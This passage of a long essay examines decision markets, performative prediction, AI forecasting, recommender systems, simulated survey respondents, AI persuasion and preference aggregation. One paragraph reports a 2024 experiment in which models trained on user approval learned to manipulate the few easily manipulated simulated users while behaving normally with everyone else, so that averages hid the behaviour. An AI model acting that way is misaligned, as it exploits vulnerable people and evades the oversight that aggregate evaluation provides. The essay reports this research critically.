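Hanson agrees that the early price was badly biased, but he regards this as a minor flaw with a known cause. The bias arises when a decision-maker uses information that arrived after traders set the price. He has discussed this problem since 1999 and advises avoiding it. The closing prices in Bailey's market were accurate, so the rule chose the right coin, but someone who acted on the prices a day earlier could have been misled.

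Dynomight replied with a case in which the bias can last until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a random number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the market immediately, a 2 reveals B's type, and any other number changes nothing. The market is therefore equally likely to end before the announcement or after it. If the price of B is above that of A when the market ends early, a B contract is worth

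U = ½(0.59) + ½(0.59 + 0.41U),

which gives about 74 cents. The price of A stays at 60 cents. If the market ends early, the organiser flips B, the worse coin.

That mistake loses only one percentage point, but the loss could easily be larger. If B had just a 45% chance of being the always-heads coin, the same calculation would give a price of 62 cents, and the organiser would still flip it instead of a coin with a 60% chance of heads. Policies resemble coin B when their effects are uncertain and people expect to learn more soon, so futarchy could favour gambles over policies whose effects are well understood.

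For cases like this, Hanson would hold a separate market just before each possible moment of decision, with "wait" as a third option. Traders would then know that no announcement could come after their bets but before the decision. He would also set the time of each decision in advance and let people with inside information trade, so that prices already reflect what the decision-makers know.

These remedies suit a council that votes on a fixed schedule better than a ministry in an emergency. Running a series of markets would also divide the same traders among them. Even in the last hour before a fixed deadline, trading produces information. A trader who buys early knows that better-informed people may trade after her, and that their trades will help determine whether her bet stands. The bias may be small by then, but a fixed deadline doesn't guarantee that it disappears.

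Letting insiders trade creates another problem. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, cite a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the policy can profit by making the worse option win. For example, she may know that the night bus is worth £60 and the current timetable £62, while their market prices are £50 and £61. If she corrects both prices, the timetable wins and she makes at most £1 a contract. If she trades last, she can instead buy bus contracts until their price rises to £60 and sell timetable contracts until theirs falls to £59. The bus then wins, her timetable trades are cancelled at no cost to her, and she makes up to £10 on each bus contract.

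Choosing at random would remove the selection bias, and Hanson lists this as a remedy too. The city could let a lottery decide one proposal in 20 and cancel the bets on the others. The lottery's result wouldn't depend on what anyone knows, so bettors would have to estimate the effect of the bus itself. But 19 times out of 20 they would just get their money back, so they would have little reason to do research. The city would also have to accept the lottery's result even when the market clearly favoured the other option, which a government might do for a timetable but probably not for a war.

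### Can someone buy a policy?

Hanson argues that people mostly couldn't get a policy adopted by manipulating the market. A developer who would gain £1 million from a policy might gladly lose £50,000 on bets to get it adopted. But if other traders know that he is buying for reasons other than information, they can make money by betting against him, and their bets push the price back. He can move the price only when others think he may know something, and sometimes they will overestimate his motive to manipulate it and push it too far the other way. His bets also make the market more profitable for informed traders, which attracts more of them. Hanson cites laboratory experiments that support this.

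Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how quickly traders undo such bets on Manifold, where users at the time bet a currency they could convert into donations to charity. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they bet on "yes" in one group until the price rose by five percentage points, bet on "no" in another until it fell by five, and left the third alone. They then recorded the prices.

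| Time after the bets | Gap between "yes" and "no" markets | Share of the gap that traders had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Earlier work had suggested that traders would quickly undo the effect of such bets. In a 1998 experiment at racetracks, for example, the effect of random bets disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi think the effect of their own bets lasted partly because the bets were small enough that the new price was still believable. Other traders may have taken that price as evidence and adjusted their estimates towards it.

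After a week, traders had closed 33% of the gap in markets with an above-average number of participants, compared with 17% in the rest. They had closed 47% in markets where the forecasting platform Metaculus provided an independent estimate for the same question, and 23% in markets where it didn't, but that difference could be due to chance. In a follow-up, the researchers moved prices by four points in 110 markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars. The results were broadly similar, and traders reversed only part of the shift.

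The markets were small. On average, 27 people had traded in each when the researchers placed their bets, and moving a price by five points cost at most $2 worth of the site's currency. In the real-money markets, the average bet was about $16. None of the markets decided a policy. Hanson argues that a market that does can't stay this small, because people on both sides would have a reason to trade. The experiment doesn't test that claim. It also doesn't refute his view that manipulation causes no bias on average, since the researchers pushed prices up as often as down.

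A city, however, decides on the night bus only once, so it benefits little if errors cancel out across hundreds of other decisions. In the example above, the two prices were £2 apart, so a shift of five points would reverse the result. Hanson suggests that a difference might have to last two consecutive weeks before it counts. That rule would stop a manipulator whose effect on the price faded within an hour, but in these markets most of the shift remained after a month.

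Wealth affects the price even without manipulation. Hanson points out that rich people who bet without good information lose money, and that the rules could limit how much each person may bet. But poor people with good information still can't bet much on it. The nurse who knows about the unfilled shifts may have only £20 to spare, so her knowledge will move the price very little unless she can persuade someone with more money to bet on it.

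### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The forecasts discussed so far affect events only through the policy chosen, but a forecast can also change the thing it describes. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analyze this effect mathematically and call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of later research, treats the effect as common wherever predictions concern people.

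Lending provides a simple invented example. A bank predicts that a share p of a group of borrowers will default, and charges them more interest the higher p is. Higher interest makes the loans harder to repay, so the share who actually default is

f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p.

If the bank predicts 20%, then 15% default. It retrains its model on the new data and predicts 15%, and 12.5% default. The next prediction is 12.5%, and the figures continue to fall until they settle at 10%, where

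p = f(p).

The bank now predicts that 10% of borrowers will default, and 10% do, so it sees no reason in its records to change anything. But half of those defaults happen only because of the interest the bank charges based on its forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point performatively stable. For a model with settings θ, let D(θ) be the data that people generate once the model is in use. A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), writes the condition as

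θ* ∈ argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ*)),

where Risk is the model's average error. In words, no other settings would have done better on the data that arose while θ* was in use. The survey compares this to an echo chamber, since nothing the bank hears contradicts what it already believes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods ends up at such points, namely those whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

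A stable model isn't always the most accurate one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that its error can exceed the lowest achievable error by an arbitrarily large amount. At the bank's stable forecast of 10%, the average squared error per borrower is 0.09. If the bank instead predicted no defaults, 5% of borrowers would default and the error would be 0.05. The second forecast is false, but it has a lower error because it makes borrowers easier to predict.

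The borrowers benefit in this case, but in others they might not. Suppose lenders withdraw from a district if they expect most businesses there to fail. If the forecast is 8% failures, credit stays available and 8% fail, whereas a forecast of 95% cuts off credit and 95% fail. Both forecasts are honest and accurate, but the average squared error is about 0.07 for the first and 0.05 for the second. A forecaster who cared only about minimizing this error would therefore choose the 95% forecast, even though it would cause most of the businesses to fail.

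*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) looks for ways to avoid rewarding a forecaster for steering events towards whatever is easiest to predict. One is to reward the forecaster for matching the outcome while treating that outcome as fixed. Prediction markets behave in roughly this way if each trader is too small to affect the price much. The forecasts are then close to self-consistent, but where they settle depends on arbitrary details such as the starting point. Accuracy can't decide between a district that survives and one that fails, because a forecast of either would be correct. Somebody therefore has to choose, and the district's residents have an interest in who that is.

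### AI forecasters

Forecasting software has improved quickly. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional human forecasters still beat AI systems, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled humans on its benchmark, ForecastBench. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, explains that parity here means the difference was statistically undetectable.

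On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants had forecast events such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and AI systems took first, second and fifth place. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

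The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only about four months. Cost may matter more than the ranking. A forecast from a team of top human forecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. At that price, a city could afford a forecast for every bus stop. Governments have already begun to buy such services. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British startup, has worked for the British government.

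Choosing a policy requires conditional forecasts, and the evidence that AI can make these well is weaker than for ordinary forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the paper thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the best humans on such questions. One advantage of an AI forecaster over a betting market is that nobody has to settle a bet, so a council can ask it what the night bus would cause, not just what usually happens in cities that introduce one. The answer is hard to check, however. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

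AI could also take over the betting in futarchy. Veniamin Veselovsky, who co-founded the forecasting startup Preseen, expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon and leave little profit for ordinary bettors. This would not directly reduce the influence of what people want, because futarchy does not use bets to express wants. But it could discourage people with local knowledge from betting. If the nurse expects to lose to software, she may not bet, and the price will not reflect the unfilled shifts unless the software learns of them some other way, such as by asking her or trying to predict what she would say.

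Better forecasts make the choice of measure more important, because the city will achieve more of whatever it measures and make fewer mistakes that happen to turn out well. A perfect forecast, like the bus program's, would have shown that withdrawing the estate's route lowers the average travel time. It could also have estimated how many people would be stranded, how many would lose their jobs and how many would move away. The council would still have to decide how much each of those losses matters compared with a faster journey for everyone else.

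## Inferring what people want instead of asking them

To weigh those losses, the council needs to know how much each one matters to the estate's residents. It could hold a meeting or send out a survey, or it could estimate the answer from ticket records, phone locations and what similar people did in other cities. Inference usually costs less than asking, and it covers people who never reply to surveys. But the residents then influence the decision without knowing that anyone has raised the question.

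### Algorithmic governmentality

Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*, call government by such inference "algorithmic governmentality", adapting Michel Foucault's word for how rulers steer conduct. They divide it into three stages. First, companies and agencies collect the data that people leave behind, such as records of purchases, journeys and searches, mostly before anyone has decided how to use it. Software then searches the data for correlations without a starting hypothesis. Finally, an organisation matches each person to a profile and acts on what people with that profile tend to do. For example, it may change the price a person sees online or refuse them a loan.

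A profiling system never asks people "to themselves describe what they are or what they could become" (in the English translation). A law addresses people as able to understand it, and they can obey it, break it or challenge it in court, whereas a profile changes what is in front of them, often without their noticing. In *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), a seminar with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, Rouvroy describes this as acting on people's reflexes and bypassing their understanding and will.

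Rouvroy and Berns accept that designers' intentions shape such systems from the start, so they don't claim that the machines govern by themselves. They also reject the idea that people are only their data. The Dutch tax office's risk scores fit their account fairly well, since parents came under suspicion through a profile they had never seen. Robodebt fits it less well, because it used one fixed rule and sent people letters asking for an explanation, though it made the explanation very hard to give.

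In an interview with the Green European Journal, Rouvroy went further and called optimisation "exactly the opposite of politics". She argued that politics is an attempt to go beyond the current state of affairs, whereas optimisation keeps that state as favourable as possible to certain interests. In the seminar, she had said that data favour the present because records contain only what happened and so omit the projects that people never managed to carry out. The estate's night bus is one such project.

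Her claim is too strong as a general statement. A parliament could vote to end coal use and then use software to find the cheapest way to do it, and the optimisation would serve a political decision to change things. It is more plausible for systems that learn their goal from behaviour, because these tend to give people more of what they already do. Researchers can test whether such systems can also serve what people say they want, and they have done so most thoroughly on social media.

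### Clicks and stated preferences

Most social media platforms rank posts by the reactions they expect. A simple version of the score for a post is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where each p is the predicted probability that the user will react in a certain way, such as liking the post or replying to it, and each w is the weight that the platform gives to that reaction. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, a reply could count for up to 27 times as much as a like. At that weight, a post with a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.1. A post with a 1% chance of a furious reply scores 0.27 and appears above it.

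The score treats a reaction as a revealed preference, meaning evidence from behaviour that the user wants to see such posts. A stated preference is what the user says she wants when asked. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user, for every tweet, whether she wanted to see more like it.

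Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. The tweets the algorithm chose were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so a company that looked only at usage would have concluded that users preferred it.

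Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the 20 or so tweets in each user's pool by the user's stated preferences. The result was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The pool was small, and users might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if it had contained more of them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that what people say they want is always good for the public.

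A later study suggests that the gap comes from the algorithm. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. Users' values correlated positively (0.30) with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but negatively (−0.15) with the values the algorithm promoted. The negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

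The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values reasonably well. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, presumably because people often reply to disagree. Replies made up under 7% of reactions, but the ranking formula gives them far more weight. The proposed explanation is that Democrats argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm responds by showing them more such posts, though Epstein and colleagues say this still needs a causal test. If so, the choice of w causes part of the problem, and a platform could reduce it by giving likes more weight than replies.

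Researchers have also tried asking people what they want and then having software act on the answers. For *News Customization with AI* (2025), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues built a news app in which a language model rewrote Associated Press articles while keeping the facts the same. Some users had sliders to make the news simpler, more cheerful or less opinionated, among other things. A control group received one version at random, without a label or sliders.

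Users who could choose a version called Facts Only spent 46% of their time in it, although it was not the default. In the group that could choose a political slant, Democrats spent 24% of their time on the liberal version and Republicans 25% on the conservative one. Hardly anyone chose more negative news. People in the control group who were given the negative version spent about as much time reading as the others did, but were less satisfied. A publisher who saw only reading times could not have discovered that they disliked it. The sliders had no measurable effect on political polarisation or factual knowledge.

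Other experiments point the same way:

- On Facebook, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, found that prompting users to choose their news sources actively brought those sources closer to the users' stated preferences.
- In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own feeds, and the results resembled a feed designed for engagement even less than feeds in random order did.
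- In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), an AI system interviewed people about what they wanted to see. They preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time. A group that filled in a structured form instead was almost evenly split.
- For *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers used people's answers to a survey about their values to set the weights of a new ranking.

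In the news app, the AI interviews and the survey of values, people described what they wanted, and software then rewrote or ranked material to match. These cases are good evidence that a profile can serve wants a person has put into words. According to the newsletter article *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, Meta has tested a similar feature on Threads that lets users ask for more or less of a topic in plain language, and YouTube has tried a comparable prompt.

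They are weaker evidence against Rouvroy's remark about politics. Each reader of the news app gets her own version and doesn't have to agree with anyone about it, whereas a city's residents have to share one bus network. When the effects are shared, somebody also has to choose the goal, and users may not like the choice. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X during the 2024 election campaign. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, most of which were designed to reduce hostility between the parties.

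Over six months, the alternative rankings reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is small, but Stray and colleagues compare it with an average rise of 0.6 points a year over recent decades. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X, so such a ranking need not ruin a platform's business, though users reported slightly worse experiences. A platform guided by users' clicks or satisfaction would not have arrived at this goal. Researchers chose it because they thought it was good for the country, and a platform that did the same would need an answer for users who asked who had decided what was good for the country.

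Even a well-meant goal can fail if the software keeps learning from users' behaviour. A short-video platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to discourage people from watching late at night. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75%. It led the recommendation system to try out content it would not normally have shown. Users liked this content, so the system began to recommend more of it. The effect lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

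### Simulated respondents

A council that wants opinions as well as clicks can now put its questions to a language model that imitates the residents. The basic method is simple. A researcher describes a person to the model, for example as a 58-year-old nurse who rents her home and has no car, then asks a survey question and records the answer the model gives in her place. She repeats this for thousands of descriptions. If w(g) is the share of the population that fits description g, and p(y | g) is the probability that the model gives answer y for it, the estimated share of people who would answer y is

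P(y) = Σ w(g) p(y | g),

added up over all the descriptions. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues built such panels from the backgrounds of real participants in American election surveys, and their simulated votes matched the participants' votes closely.

A more detailed version uses interviews. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions from a long-running social survey as that person. Its answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the simulations were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Simulations given only basic facts such as age, sex and political views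 reached 71% on the same scale, so the interviews improved accuracy, but most of it was achievable without them.

Results outside that kind of survey have been less impressive. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies for *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), comparing real people with simulated "twins" based on each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and her twin's averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. The additional information about each person helped predict how people differed from one another but did little to improve estimates of the average answer.

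A simulated survey can get the average right while getting nearly every individual wrong. Suppose half the residents of a housing estate rate a proposed bus route at 20 out of 100 and the other half rate it at 80. A simulated panel in which everyone answers 50 has the correct average but makes a divided estate look lukewarm. James Bisbee and colleagues reported a milder form of this problem in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). ChatGPT's average ratings of social groups came close to those in a national survey, but its ratings varied less than real people's, and the same prompt produced different results three months later.

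Errors about minorities are especially easy to miss. If 80% of a group that makes up 5% of a city want a service, and the model puts the figure at 40%, the citywide estimate is off by only two percentage points, and a council checking the total would probably accept it. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. When a model was asked to answer as a member of a group, its answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of that group more than members' own answers. The models also made members of a group sound too much alike. In the study by Peng and colleagues, accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, who probably also find it easier to make themselves heard in other ways.

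Market-research companies already sell panels of simulated respondents. Public bodies seem to have been more cautious, and the better-known government tools analyze what real people have written. In 2025, for example, the British government tested a program called Consult by having it sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Respondents to such a consultation know they were consulted, and can point to their own words if the program misreads them.

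### When the prediction is right

Even if the simulations improved until they always gave the answer the person would have given, it would still make a difference whether the council asked the person. For example, the council might ask the nurse's simulation whether she would accept losing the night bus in return for a lower council tax, and get the same yes that she would have given.

Asking a resident tells her that the council is considering the change. She might mention it to her sister, who works nights, and change her mind by morning. She might ask how much the bus costs and find out that a smaller one would do. Or she might refuse to answer because she thinks it unfair to make residents buy back a service that other districts get free. The simulation correctly predicted her answer to one question on one evening, but using it instead of asking her removed her chance to reach a different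 answer. A better simulation could include the sister and the sleepless night, and predict what she would decide after thinking it over, without her having done that thinking.

When she agrees to something herself, she also gives the council permission and takes on some responsibility for the result, which a prediction of her agreement can't do. A bank can't collect repayments on a loan agreement the customer never signed, even if it could predict with certainty that she would sign. And if she objects, she can hold the council to her objection later, whereas her simulation's objection is in a file she has probably never seen.

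Inferring what people want is much easier to justify when nobody can ask them. Doctors who treat an unconscious patient usually ask the family what she would have wanted. In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that relatives and other representatives got this right only 68% of the time. Software that predicted patients' wishes more accurately would help doctors follow them, and it would not replace a conversation the patient could have had. The same may be partly true of residents who never answer consultations. If a council would otherwise hear only from retired homeowners, simulating a night-shift worker's answers may be better than leaving such workers out, as long as the council treats the simulation as a reason to find and ask real ones. When a model predicts participants' views inside a discussion, by contrast, they can reject its suggestions.

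### Shifting a user's taste

So far the person's wants have been there for the software to find. A system that interacts with someone repeatedly can also change them. Suppose a video app shows Leo one video in each of ten rounds and counts his clicks. He likes woodworking, and if the app caters to that taste, he clicks half the time, which gives an expected 5 clicks. If it shows him videos of strangers arguing, he clicks only 30% of the time for the first three rounds. By then he has acquired the taste, and he clicks 80% of the time in the other seven. The expected total is

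3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.5.

An app that maximises clicks over all ten rounds therefore shifts Leo's taste, even if none of its designers thought of doing so. Over N rounds, catering to his taste gets 0.5N clicks and shifting it gets 0.8N − 1.5, so shifting gets more only if N is greater than 5. An app that maximised only the next click would leave his taste alone, unless it happened to show him the other videos. Designers who make a system plan further ahead, perhaps so that it stops favouring clickbait, also increase what it can gain by changing its users' tastes.

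Leo clicks more than he used to, so the click record doesn't show that anything is wrong. He might even say in a survey that the app understands him. This is the performative prediction described in the previous section, applied to wants. The forecast that he will click on arguments becomes accurate because the app acted on it.

Real systems can shift opinions too, though the effects are less clear-cut. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved some opinions on current political issues in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow after it was switched off. Gauthier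 and colleagues detected no change in which party people supported.

Training chatbots on users' approval may create a similar incentive. In a 2024 experiment, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. An average over all users would barely have shown the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but not how often it occurs in commercial products.

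### By which wants to judge

Whether the app served Leo well depends on which of his tastes counts. Carroll and others set out the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Let θₜ stand for what a person wants in round t, and let R(a, θ) be the value of showing her video a, judged by wants θ. A designer could add up the value of each video by the wants the person has when she sees it, R(aₜ, θₜ), by those she started with, R(aₜ, θ₀), or by those she ends up with, R(aₜ, θ_T). If a click rate measures how much Leo values a video, the three standards give these totals:

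| Standard | Cater to woodworking | Shift to arguments |
|---|---|---|
| His wants at the time | 5 | 6.5 |
| His wants at the start | 5 | 3 |
| His wants at the end | 5 | 8 |

Judging by what he wants at the end favours the shift even more than counting clicks does, because with his new taste he also approves of the first three rounds. Using what he wanted at the start instead protects him from the app, but it would also stop a music teacher from introducing him to jazz. The figures could be identical for jazz and for arguments.

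Carroll and his co-authors compare eight such standards and conclude that each either rewards influence people would object to or is too cautious to be much use. One of the more cautious standards allows a system to act only if, by every set of wants the person might have, she is at least as well off as she would have been without it. The arguments fail that test, since Leo's original taste gives them 3 instead of 5, but jazz fails it too. There may be no formula that gets both cases right. Specifying the goal more carefully may therefore not fix the problem, since a system can't simply maximise "what the user wants" when its own actions help determine what that is.

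Philosophers described this problem long before recommendation systems existed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He used the term "adaptive preferences" for cases where people stop wanting what they can't have, through a process they neither choose nor notice. Suppose the estate loses its bus and, five years later, the residents say they don't care about going into town. They would report being content in a survey, and software trained on their movements would predict little demand for a bus. On Elster's view, their contentment can't justify cutting the bus service, because it is a result of the cut.

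Elster distinguished adaptation from learning, and from deliberately changing one's own character. A woman who trains herself to enjoy running because she wants to be a runner has chosen her new taste. In Frankfurt's terms, she has the will she wants. To tell adaptation from learning, one can restore the missing option. If the bus comes back and the residents soon start going to the cinema again, they had only got used to going without it. If they have tried both and still prefer the estate's own café, they have learned something about what they like.

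The test is less reliable when a system has changed more than one thing. In the experiment on X, switching off the algorithm did not put users back where they started, because they kept following their new accounts, which went on supplying the same kind of material. Keeping those accounts therefore doesn't necessarily show that users had learned what they wanted to read. For Leo, a fair test would be to fill his feed with woodworking again for a few weeks, tell him what the app had done, and ask which feed he would rather have. This relies on a stated preference, with all its faults, but he would be judging the process as well as its result.

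### Persuasion by AI

An AI system can also change people's minds by giving them reasons. This is closer to ordinary politics than to what Rouvroy and Berns describe, because a person who hears an argument can answer it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested how persuasive AI systems are, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

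In the main experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

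| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

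The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write rather than from rhetorical skill. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI replied almost at once with 294. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. Without those limits, it could present far more claims than a person could, or than the listener could check in 14 minutes. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with almost 77,000 participants, found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

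The setting probably favored the AI in some respects. Everyone communicated by text, which suits a language model better than a canvasser used to talking to people. The participants had agreed to take part for pay, whereas a voter can close the window after one message. They also rated the policy as soon as the conversation ended, so the main results don't show how much of the shift would last until polling day. Each participant heard from only one persuader. In a real campaign the other side would reply, perhaps with its own AI, and the two might largely cancel out if both sides could afford it.

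If only one side can persuade people cheaply, it becomes harder to test whether decisions respond to what people want, because a common test is whether the decisions match those wants. A council that closes a housing estate's bus route and then has an AI system talk to each resident for 15 minutes could bring residents to agree with the closure without changing its decision. To judge whether the council had been responsive, one would have to know what residents wanted before the conversations, who paid for the conversations, and whether anything residents said in them could have kept the route open.

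## Combining preferences by rule

The council could avoid both guesswork and persuasion by asking residents to rank the options and having its software carry out the winning option. Optimisation would then not crowd out what people want, because the software would be optimising for it. This reply to the critics relies on preference aggregation, which combines many people's preferences into one decision by a fixed rule. Unlike deferred acceptance, it gives everyone the same result. Researchers call the study of such rules social choice theory.

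### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three residents have to agree on how the city should spend a small grant.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Night bus | Hospital bus | Lower fares |
| Emil | Hospital bus | Lower fares | Night bus |
| Farah | Lower fares | Night bus | Hospital bus |

Dina and Farah prefer the night bus to the hospital bus. Dina and Emil prefer the hospital bus to lower fares, and Emil and Farah prefer lower fares to the night bus. Whichever option the council picks, two of the three residents would prefer the same alternative. The majority's preferences are circular even though each resident's ranking is consistent. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chair can determine the result by setting the order of the votes.

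In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, and set four conditions:

- The rule gives a result for any set of rankings that people might submit.
- The result ranks all the options and never runs in a circle.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
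- Whether the result puts A above B depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on what anyone thinks of C.

The only rules that satisfy all four are dictatorships, in which the result follows one person's preferences whatever everybody else wants.

Majority rule avoids this problem when there are only two options. Majorities also don't run in a circle if everyone sees the options as points on a line, such as a small, medium or large transport budget, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The theorem covers only rankings. Dina could instead rate the night bus 9 out of 10 and the hospital bus only 2, but someone would then have to decide whether her 9 means the same as Emil's.

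Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the usual solution is to relax the fourth condition and let opinions about C affect the order of A and B. Many rules do this, and they can produce different results. In an example with 23 voters, 4 rank the options A > B > C, 4 rank them A > C > B, 9 rank them B > C > A, 4 rank them C > A > B, and 2 rank them C > B > A.

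| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
| Instant run-off | Removes the option with the fewest first places and passes on its votes | A, by 12 votes to 11 |
| Ranked pairs | Breaks a circle by ignoring its narrowest majority | B |

All three rules count every voter equally. There is no way to tell from the ballots which rule to use, so whoever picks the rule also determines the winner.

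### Training on pairwise judgements

AI companies also combine people's preferences, though they seldom describe it as voting. A language model trained only on internet text may ramble or give dangerous advice, so companies improve it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model generates two answers to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers. The company then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

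To get from choices to scores, companies commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable.

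Chess ratings use a similar formula, which suits chess because a player's strength doesn't depend much on who is watching. When applied to answers, the formula assumes that each answer has one true quality, which annotators perceive with some error. If half the annotators want a blunt answer and half a gentle one, the model treats them all as undecided. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes annotators interchangeable, much as the scheduling program did with Ana and Ben.

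### An unannounced Borda count

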